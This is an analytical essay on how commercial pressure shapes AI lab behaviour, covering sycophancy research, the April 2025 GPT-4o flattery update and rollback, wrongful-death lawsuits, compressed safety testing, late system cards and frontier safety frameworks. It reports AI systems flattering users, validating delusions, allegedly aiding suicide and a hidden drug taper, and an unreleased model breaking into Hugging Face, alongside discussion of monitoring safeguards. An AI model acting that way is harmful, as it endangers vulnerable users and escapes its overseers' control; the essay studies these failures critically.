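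These participants also rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They trusted the flattering AI more and said they were more likely to use it again. A lab that tracks thumbs-up ratings, A/B tests or subscriptions would count these reactions as success, and its data would not show the damage to a friendship.

Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after one conversation. They didn't follow participants to see whether they apologised, stayed angry or came back to the chatbot. Someone who lost a friend after taking the chatbot's advice might later trust it less, but only if they connected the loss with the advice. That might be hard to do after the chatbot had told them they were in the right.

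Other qualities can also outweigh a 9% preference. If a rival's honest chatbot were clearly better at coding or research, many users would probably choose it despite some bluntness. Flattery should matter most when competing models are about equally capable, or when the user mainly wants someone to talk to.

### When more capable models are also safer

Most of what people gain from new models seems to come from capability rather than likability. Caoui estimated how much better off consumers became as labs released new models between July 2024 and July 2025. He attributed 61% of the average user's gain, and 71% of the gain for coding, to what he called model intelligence, measured by benchmark scores, reasoning ability and how much text a model could handle at once.

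For practical advice, however, 44% to 47% of the gain came from tone, readability and formatting. Cheng and colleagues also studied this area, where users often have no correct answer to check against. A lab can get much further through manner alone with people seeking advice than with programmers, who need code that works. Some of this is a real benefit, since clear and friendly advice is easier to use, but Arena votes can't show whether users preferred an answer because it was friendly or because it flattered them.

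If customers prefer more capable models, commercial pressure could improve safety scores too. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with both capability and the amount of computing used in training. The title refers to the risk that labs present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

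For example, suppose a lab's old model scored 80 on a safety test and its new one scores 90. If an equal gain in capability usually adds 9 points at other labs, only 1 point of the increase may reflect special care by this lab. To judge a lab's effort on safety, outsiders should therefore compare models of similar capability, or look for tests on which capable models don't automatically do well.

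The other 9 points still have some value. If a test measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the model's users benefit from a higher score however the lab achieved it. Chen's claim that trying to rank higher makes models less accurate is therefore most plausible for the part of the rank that comes from style.

Other problems may not shrink as models improve. Georgetown Law cites research suggesting that larger models can be more sycophantic. A more capable model could also do more damage if someone got past its safeguards. A better score on a test that mostly tracks capability is therefore not evidence that a lab has dealt with sycophancy or severe risks.

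Labs can also reward accuracy directly. El and Zou rewarded only persuasion, whereas OpenAI, for example, also rewards correctness and safety. Suppose users rate a flattering falsehood at 0.9 on average and the honest answer at 0.6, and the lab adds a bonus w for every answer that passes a truth check. If the check is always right, the honest answer scores higher when w exceeds 0.3. If the check wrongly passes half of the falsehoods, w must exceed 0.6. If it passes falsehoods as often as honest answers, no bonus will make the honest answer score higher.

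Labs can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically, so training on approval needn't make a model worse at those tasks. Personal advice is much harder to check. In the booking experiment, the filter stopped the lies but missed the subtler manipulation, even though the facts were simple.

Small simulations can't show how well a frontier lab's combination of training signals keeps a model accurate and safe. The lab could find out by training two copies of the same model, one with user ratings and one without, and asking experts to check both copies' answers. The experts would need to include long conversations with people in distress, because a model could pass every test of general knowledge and still flatter the users whom flattery would harm most.

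## What happened when OpenAI trained ChatGPT on what users liked?

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is the closest thing to that comparison on a frontier model. The company launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 after compressed safety testing, and a year later it was still the default model for most users. OpenAI has published its own review of what went wrong with it, and two newspapers have added details from current and former staff, many of them unnamed.

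The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers shown side by side, a method known inside the company as LUPO. Early versions gained little on internal reasoning tests but did far better than expected on Arena. Some staff warned against overusing this feedback.

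The Arena result makes sense because a ChatGPT user who picks one of two answers is doing almost the same thing as an Arena visitor. Developers usually train models on such choices using the same Bradley–Terry formula as Arena, but they apply it to single answers instead of whole models. LUPO may differ in detail, but a model that learns to please ChatGPT's users should also rise on Arena if the two groups have similar tastes. OpenAI could therefore have climbed the leaderboard without training on Arena's questions or trying to win its votes.

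If the Journal's sources are right, a frontier model can win many more votes while reasoning about as well as before. This only partly supports the claim that a model can rise in rank without getting better. Users may have preferred GPT-4o's answers because they were clearer or followed the request more closely, which reasoning tests wouldn't measure. The Arena result also doesn't show that GPT-4o had become less accurate.

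### The update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them in a single model. The update of 25 April 2025 included changes to the use of user feedback and memory, as well as fresher training data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

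Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores honest criticism at 0.8 and flattery at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 70% of the total, criticism scores 0.74 and flattery 0.62. Suppose three changes each cut the primary signal's share by 8 percentage points. After any one of them, criticism still scores 0.07 higher, so a team that tested the changes one at a time would see no problem. After all three, the primary signal counts for only 46%, and flattery scores slightly higher than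 criticism.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about a day.

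Anyone could see that the soggy cereal answer was silly, and public embarrassment led OpenAI to correct this mistake within days. The economic case for competition would predict such a quick correction when a fault is obvious and easy to fix.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help if people tire of flattery, but if they don't, measuring satisfaction over months could reward the same fault. OpenAI's own testers had apparently come back more often to the flattering version.

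### What OpenAI knew before the launch

That detail about testers comes from a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The Times had sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, but OpenAI's own review confirms the main events.

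According to the Times, engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. OpenAI then gave these to some users in A/B tests and chose among them based on users' approval. Four employees said that people preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy, so a version could win by flattering users without being marked down for it.

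As a final check, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in what staff called a "vibe check". A team member told the Times that the model felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is different. It says some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed flattery outside those tests. The managers who approved HH gave too little weight to a vague warning if they heard only that the model felt off, but if they had heard about the flattery, they knowingly released a model that broke OpenAI's published rules on behaviour.

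OpenAI admits that it launched the update because users who tried it had responded well, and that this "was the wrong call". The admission comes from the company itself, so it is strong evidence that training for approval can make a frontier model worse, and that a lab can give good user data more weight than the doubts of experienced testers.

OpenAI had reason to foresee the need for a sycophancy test. A researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI was already working on its own tests but had not made them part of its launch process. After the rollback, it promised to do so and said it would block launches over problems with a model's personality, even when A/B tests looked good.

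### The people counting return visits

The Times also describes how OpenAI came to care about return visits. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial among colleagues who judged their work by whether it advanced research, and Turley recalled them asking why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

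Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company looks at whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but a return visit counts the same whether the person needs help with a spreadsheet or believes the chatbot has revealed a conspiracy.

OpenAI had some warning about this. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed surveys from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or unwell people may use a chatbot more. But anyone judging satisfaction by return visits would have counted these heavy users among ChatGPT's most satisfied customers.

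This evidence shows that a usage measure closely tied to revenue had become important to the people choosing between models. It does not confirm Chen's story about promotion. The staff who spoke to the Times described usage targets, while Chen's researchers talked about Arena, and the Times did not report that anyone's pay or promotion depended on launching HH.

### The version that stayed

Rolling back HH did not remove the flattery. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, called GG internally, and said publicly that this version's behaviour was more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had improved ChatGPT's performance in mathematics, science and coding.

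This is almost the reverse of Chen's complaint. The researchers he described supposedly gave up accuracy to gain approval, whereas OpenAI kept an overly approving model because it was better at hard problems. A customer who used ChatGPT for code may well have been better off with GG, but people who used the same model for personal advice were worse off.

In March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. At the time, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

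The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Reporters can't find every case, and the people they do find aren't a random sample, so we can't infer from these numbers how common such crises were or how many would have happened anyway.

### The lawsuits and the dispute over cause

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, according to the Times, and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him information about a method. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August. Most or all of these conversations took place before OpenAI released HH in April, so that update can't be the main explanation for what ChatGPT wrote to him.

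OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* (Thubron) reports that the company blamed his improper use of the chatbot, citing terms that forbid asking it for advice about suicide. OpenAI also said he had described having suicidal thoughts since the age of 11 and had told ChatGPT that people he reached out to had ignored him. The company argued that his parents had quoted selectively from the conversations. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and said OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

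If Adam Raine had been suicidal for years, it is harder to know whether he would have lived without ChatGPT. The conversations could still have made a difference, and a person already at risk may be the most easily influenced. The full record of the conversations, which is sealed, would show what the chatbot wrote, but not what he would have done if it had answered differently. After the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

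Numbers for all users have a similar problem. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, its safety team estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 people out of 800 million. Many of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, and the estimate has no comparison group.

If OpenAI assigned users to HH at random in its A/B tests, it could compare how often signs of crisis appeared in their conversations and in those of users who had the older version. Such a test would have to be very large. If 0.07% of users showed these signs, a group of 100,000 would include only 70 of them. An increase of a tenth under HH would add 7 cases, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 12 between two groups of this size.

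The courts haven't settled the matter either. In February 2026, a California judge coordinated twelve cases (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The lawyers who requested this coordination listed "heightened sycophancy" among ChatGPT's design defects, alongside its memory and humanlike manner, and alleged that OpenAI had not tested ChatGPT properly. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. The judge decided only that one court should manage the cases.

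A federal court also let Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate continue its lawsuit against OpenAI. Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT told him she was spying on him and had tried to kill him. OpenAI wanted the case dismissed because his mother's estate was already suing in a state court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled in April 2026 that the two cases were different enough for both to proceed. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

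The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of putting profit before safety. To support Chen's argument, they would have to prove both that the chatbot contributed to the harm and that it behaved as it did because OpenAI wanted approval or growth. OpenAI's review already provides some evidence for the second point for the April update, but much less for earlier versions.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

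OpenAI made its next default model, GPT-5, less agreeable. The model, released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, tested it with psychiatrists at Stanford University and found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement. But GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns over long conversations and responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

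So OpenAI improved the behaviour that had embarrassed it, despite commercial pressure. Customers then objected to some of the changes. Many said GPT-5 was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Others were angry because OpenAI had replaced the menu for choosing a model with an automatic system, which disrupted the way they worked. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, several people announced they had cancelled their subscriptions.

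Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying Plus subscribers. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman admitting that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 "performs better in most ways". Altman later conceded that OpenAI had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025).

This is better evidence of what consumers reward than Chen offered of what business buyers reward. Some paying customers wanted the model they liked, rather than the one OpenAI considered more capable, and OpenAI gave it to them. Their reasons had little to do with leaderboard rank. It is unclear how much money was at stake, because a few angry posts about cancelled subscriptions don't show how many people left.

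OpenAI's compromise protected people who stayed with the default model, but it did less to protect those most attached to GPT-4o, because they were the most likely to pay to keep it.

By October, according to the Times, Turley had declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees who had access to OpenAI's Slack said he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Adding warmth was the obvious response to the complaint that people didn't connect with the model, though a team could also meet the goal with a faster app or better answers.

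In the same month, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Customers could choose a personality, and adults would later be able to have erotic conversations with it. OpenAI had banned developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after employees argued over Replika, an app whose users fell in love with its chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who did policy research at OpenAI at the time, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

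A choice of personalities may be safer than a single model that flatters everyone. A chatbot can be warm and still tell someone that their business plan is bad. But the people who choose the friendliest setting may be the ones who most need to hear disagreement, so OpenAI would have to test each personality on long, difficult conversations.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from GPT-4o's fans had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, 2026). The percentage is a little misleading, because most users had no paid plan and couldn't choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of 800 million users would be 800,000 people. Some of them protested again, in part because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This time OpenAI did not give in, though it had much less to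 lose than in August.

Another lawsuit now concerns GPT-4o's extra months in ChatGPT. In January 2026, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT about reducing her medication because she worried that it affected her speech in job interviews. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days and at times encouraged her to hide the reduction from her doctors. She died on or about 12 February. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times.

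OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. No court has ruled on the parents' claims. If the parents are right, bringing back a popular model led to harm that surveys of its fans would not have revealed.

Other allegations go beyond GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents claim that the chatbot reinforced troubling ideas about life and death for three months, and that OpenAI alerted nobody when he asked about ending his life. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* covered the San Francisco cases on 1 December 2026, the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally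 responsible.

### The code red

On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 drew strong reviews and high benchmark scores. He told staff to pause side projects such as Sora for eight weeks and focus on ChatGPT. The company also delayed a personal assistant, shopping agents and advertising tools, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT as Google’s Gemini surges*. OpenAI was willing to put off some new sources of income to keep its main product popular. It had to keep its users because it was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed subscription revenue to grow, as Fortune (2025) explained.

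In his memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues say that the earlier shift towards these signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but had also significantly increased the number of daily users shown on OpenAI's internal dashboards. Altman reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now enjoy the benefits.

He may have been right. By then OpenAI had promised sycophancy tests and was publishing scores for emotional reliance, neither of which had been in place for HH in April. User signals are also useful, since a thumbs down often means that an answer was wrong. The memo shows that OpenAI wanted to use these signals more, but the risk depends on how heavily it weighted them and what else it rewarded.

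The Journal also reported that Altman wanted OpenAI to top Arena again. This is the best public evidence for Chen's claim that labs care about their rank, because it came from the chief executive of a leading lab. It does not confirm Chen's explanation that salespeople need a high rank to win over business buyers. Altman was reacting to a rival that threatened ChatGPT's public popularity, and he could have wanted first place to gain publicity, attract investors or raise morale.

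Ten days after the memo, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, less than a month after GPT-5.1. The Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time. Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had determined the date. She said the extra resources had helped, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

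OpenAI said that it had been building GPT-5.2 for many months and that business customers had been trying it for several weeks. If so, the model existed before the code red and can't have resulted from the memo's call for more user signals. Ten days would also have been far too short to build it.

But a model can take months to develop and still be released early. According to The American Bazaar, Altman had already promised in his memo that a new reasoning model, which beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, would come out the following week. The release date was therefore at least roughly set when he declared the code red. Simo's denial could still be true if OpenAI had moved the release up in November, when Gemini 3 came out, or if managers had turned down requests for a delay.

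Those employees may have wanted the time to make the model more capable rather than to test its safety, and a lab that ships a slightly worse product on time hasn't necessarily cut its safety tests. Simo said that GPT-5.2 was better than earlier models on nearly every dimension of safety, including self-harm and emotional reliance, and that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. She was relying on the company's own tests, and early customers such as Zoom, Shopify and the legal start-up Harvey couldn't provide an independent check on safety. They were testing whether the model did their work, and had little chance to see how it responded to someone in distress.

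OpenAI used GDPval, a test of professional work that it had designed, to help sell GPT-5.2 to businesses. The model matched or beat human experts on 70.9% of the tasks, compared with 59.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. So OpenAI was seeking a higher place on Arena while showing businesses a score from a test closer to the work they would pay for.

Altman soon said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected the code red to end in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Simo, who has since left the company, later used the phrase "code red" about catching up with Anthropic in business products. DT Next's *High-wire act* reports that OpenAI then decided to invest in its coding tools, whose customers can run the code to see whether it works. OpenAI was also building advertising into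 ChatGPT, which gives it another reason to keep people talking to the chatbot.

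## Have labs cut testing or lowered their standards to keep up?

Some OpenAI employees wanted more time before GPT-5.2's release, perhaps only to make it a better product. With GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024, the safety tests were short of time. The Washington Post reported that July that testers had squeezed their checks for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before these tests began. Three people familiar with the matter said safety staff felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

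The tests came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks, and GPT-4o was the first big launch to go through them. A representative of the team that ran the tests confirmed that they took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said this was enough time to complete them. Neither side disputes the length of the tests, but they disagree about whether it mattered.

To save time later, the team had held practice runs for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results, to expect little time for its review. In April the representative and company leaders agreed that if the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

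The fallback plan makes the launch look less reckless than the party alone suggests, because a bad result could have changed which model the public got. But the plan also protected the launch date, so it was much less useful for an ambiguous result that needed another two weeks of work than for an alarming one.

GPT-4o also had more than one week of testing in total. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers worked on the model from early March to late June. They started on unfinished versions about two months before the launch and continued for about six weeks after it. Some of the later work may have covered multimedia features that OpenAI said it had held back to continue its safety work. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and promised to allow more time in future.

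Later in 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference. According to the Journal, safety staff first cleared the model on incomplete data, and a fuller analysis after the launch found that it exceeded the company's internal standard for persuasion. No other public account comes as close to showing that a rushed test missed something. But OpenAI eventually rated GPT-4o's persuasion as borderline "medium", and the rules published with the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) allowed it to release models rated medium or below. So the fuller analysis might not have stopped the launch even if it had come first, and nobody has linked the finding to any harm.

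### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months. Testers of o3, a much more capable model trained to reason at length before answering, had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. A current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said the company should be getting more cautious, not less.

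OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This defence has merit, because GPT-4 was a large jump and its testers had to invent many methods that later teams could reuse. The six-month figure also doesn't measure how many people were testing or for how many hours. But the testers complained of having fewer resources as well as less time, which better software alone wouldn't explain.

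A few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*. According to the framework, every model it covers goes through automated tests called "scalable evaluations", with thresholds that OpenAI sets beforehand. The Safety Advisory Group can then order "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies in biology. If a model stays below the thresholds, the group may recommend no further action.

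So a model can launch quickly when its automated scores look safe, while experts do the slow, expensive work on the doubtful cases. This is a sensible use of their time if the automated tests measure the right things, which OpenAI says deep dives help to check. OpenAI also treats any one-off test as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

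GPT-4's own history shows what a short test might miss. According to Windows Central, one person familiar with the tests said that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months in. Suppose that a flaw takes a team 60 days to find on average, and that the team is equally likely to find it on each day that it keeps looking. The chance of finding it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/60).

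The team has a 95% chance of success in 180 days, but only 11% in one week. If automation makes the search ten times faster, the chance within a week rises to 69%. The search would have to be about 26 times faster for one week to match 180 days. That speed-up is possible for tests that a computer can score. It is much less likely for dangers that nobody has thought of yet, because someone has to imagine a danger before writing an automated test for it.

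In October 2024, Anthropic relaxed a testing rule for reasons that had no obvious connection to rivals. Its first safety policy had required tests at least every three months. Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, and said the frequent deadlines had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their methods. It also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late.

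Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as giving it many attempts and keeping the best. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task on 10% of single attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Anthropic judged that the gaps posed minimal risk, but no outsider appears to have checked that judgement.

### Who says the tests were too short?

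Most of the people who say OpenAI rushed its tests are unnamed or have left the company. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the safety of far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date". He had resigned in February 2024, so he was describing a pattern from before the week in May.

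Safety staff see the risks of a launch more clearly than its benefits, and they may want more time than any manager would give them, but they also know what work they left undone. The anonymous sources said they feared retaliation, which would explain their anonymity whether or not their account is fair. Their central claims are largely undisputed, because OpenAI conceded both the single week of testing in 2024 and the shorter tests of 2025.

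These accounts cover 2024 and early 2025. Labs don't appear to publish how many days each round of tests took, so outsiders can't easily extend the comparison to the models of 2026. The computing used by one safeguard is better documented for 2026. OpenAI now runs a system that checks every token its most capable models produce during certain kinds of training and use, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that this adds roughly 20% to the computing required. OpenAI's choice to accept that increase suggests that it doesn't care only about speed.

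OpenAI made the monitoring system mandatory after an unreleased model it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model in this way, and the missing safeguard allowed harm to Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. That misjudgement is the reported cause, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI skipped the monitoring to save time or beat a rival.

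The breach also shows that counting the days between the end of training and launch can miss an important part of the risk, because a model that is dangerous inside the lab needs checks well before anyone sets a launch date. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

### Missing and late system cards

Outsiders usually learn what a lab tested from the system card, so a lab that publishes one late leaves its early users to take the tests on trust. OpenAI dated GPT-4o's card 8 August 2024, almost three months after the launch. Three more cases followed in 2025:

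| Model | Released | Safety report | What the lab or its adviser said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | About three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None of its own | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | The following month | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

The reason OpenAI gave TechCrunch is plausible for severe risks. GPT-4.1 was a model for developers, and OpenAI already had more capable reasoning models. Under the framework OpenAI published the same week, small updates need new tests only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. OpenAI also promises there to publish results for "major deployments", but it decides which launches are major. A developer building a medical chatbot on GPT-4.1 would also have wanted to know how often the model made things up, regardless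 of whether it could help someone build a weapon.

Google's reason is weaker because calling a model experimental tells users that it may change, but doesn't reduce the harm it could do to the many people already using it.

Despite the missing card, xAI may well have tested Grok 4 carefully before the launch, but until it published the results, nobody outside the company could tell how careful the tests were. Most reviewers and customers form their opinion of a model in its first weeks, so a lab with disappointing safety results would have some reason to publish them late.

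Practice looked more regular by autumn 2026. OpenAI's list of safety publications, *Safety*, includes an October 2026 addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card that covers GPT-6.1 Terra. An addendum is a reasonable way to cover a related model, as long as it reports new tests wherever the new model behaves differently.

Anthropic publishes system cards with its models. It now also issues Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. With system cards alone, a lab could avoid disclosure by not releasing a model.

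Governments have also started to turn some of these voluntary promises into legal requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the European Union has a code of practice under its AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets such rules, while its Preparedness Framework covers the company's own practices, which are sometimes stricter.

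OpenAI's legal framework is broader than its Preparedness Framework in at least one respect. It now covers "harmful manipulation", while in April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, saying it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) described that change as turning a mandatory test for disinformation into a voluntary one. A legal rule is also harder to drop than a company policy when a rival launches something.

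### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework says that if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires for that kind of capability. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

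The argument for the clause is that a safeguard does little good if criminals can use another model. Suppose 1,000 people ask OpenAI's model for dangerous help and its safeguards stop 950 of them. If all 950 then go to an equally capable rival with no safeguards, all 1,000 would get help anyway, and OpenAI's safeguards would only inconvenience honest customers.

But the numbers are very different if only one in five of the people OpenAI stops tries the rival. With the original safeguards, 240 people get help: 50 from OpenAI and 190 from the rival. If OpenAI weakens its safeguards to stop only half of the requests, 600 people get help. OpenAI's model would still be more protective than the rival's, so the last condition alone wouldn't prevent this. The condition about overall risk would prevent it, if OpenAI correctly estimated how many people switch.

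OpenAI would make that estimate itself, while losing customers to a less restrictive competitor. The clause does require it to share information supporting its claim to be more protective. Fortune reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. The race model described earlier gives critics a reason to worry, because each team in it takes less care when it expects the others to take less care.

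The clause would be hard to use honestly because OpenAI would have to know how well a rival's safeguards worked. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published after its September 2026 pause, complains that the company makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. The clause requires a public announcement when OpenAI invokes it, and OpenAI appears not to have made one.

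A less conspicuous passage in the same framework may matter more. The Safety Advisory Group considers four things when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. One is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what rivals have already released and how well they appear to protect it. This is part of the ordinary review, and the passage doesn't require a public announcement. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

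The framework has also fallen behind OpenAI's models. In April 2025 the company said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached "Critical", the highest level of danger. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite because the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, with the rewrite still under way. The company's safety publications from 7 October to 9 November don't include a new version. OpenAI did impose stronger safeguards on Astra, but without an updated framework, outsiders had no complete written standard to hold it to.

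Google's Frontier Safety Framework takes a similar but looser approach. The February 2025 version said that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google argued that one company's security has much less value to society if other companies don't match it. This is true of dangers that any leading model could cause, but less so when only the most capable model could cause them. If Google has that model, its security matters most when no other company has a model as capable.

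### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic went further than either of them in its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. As quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

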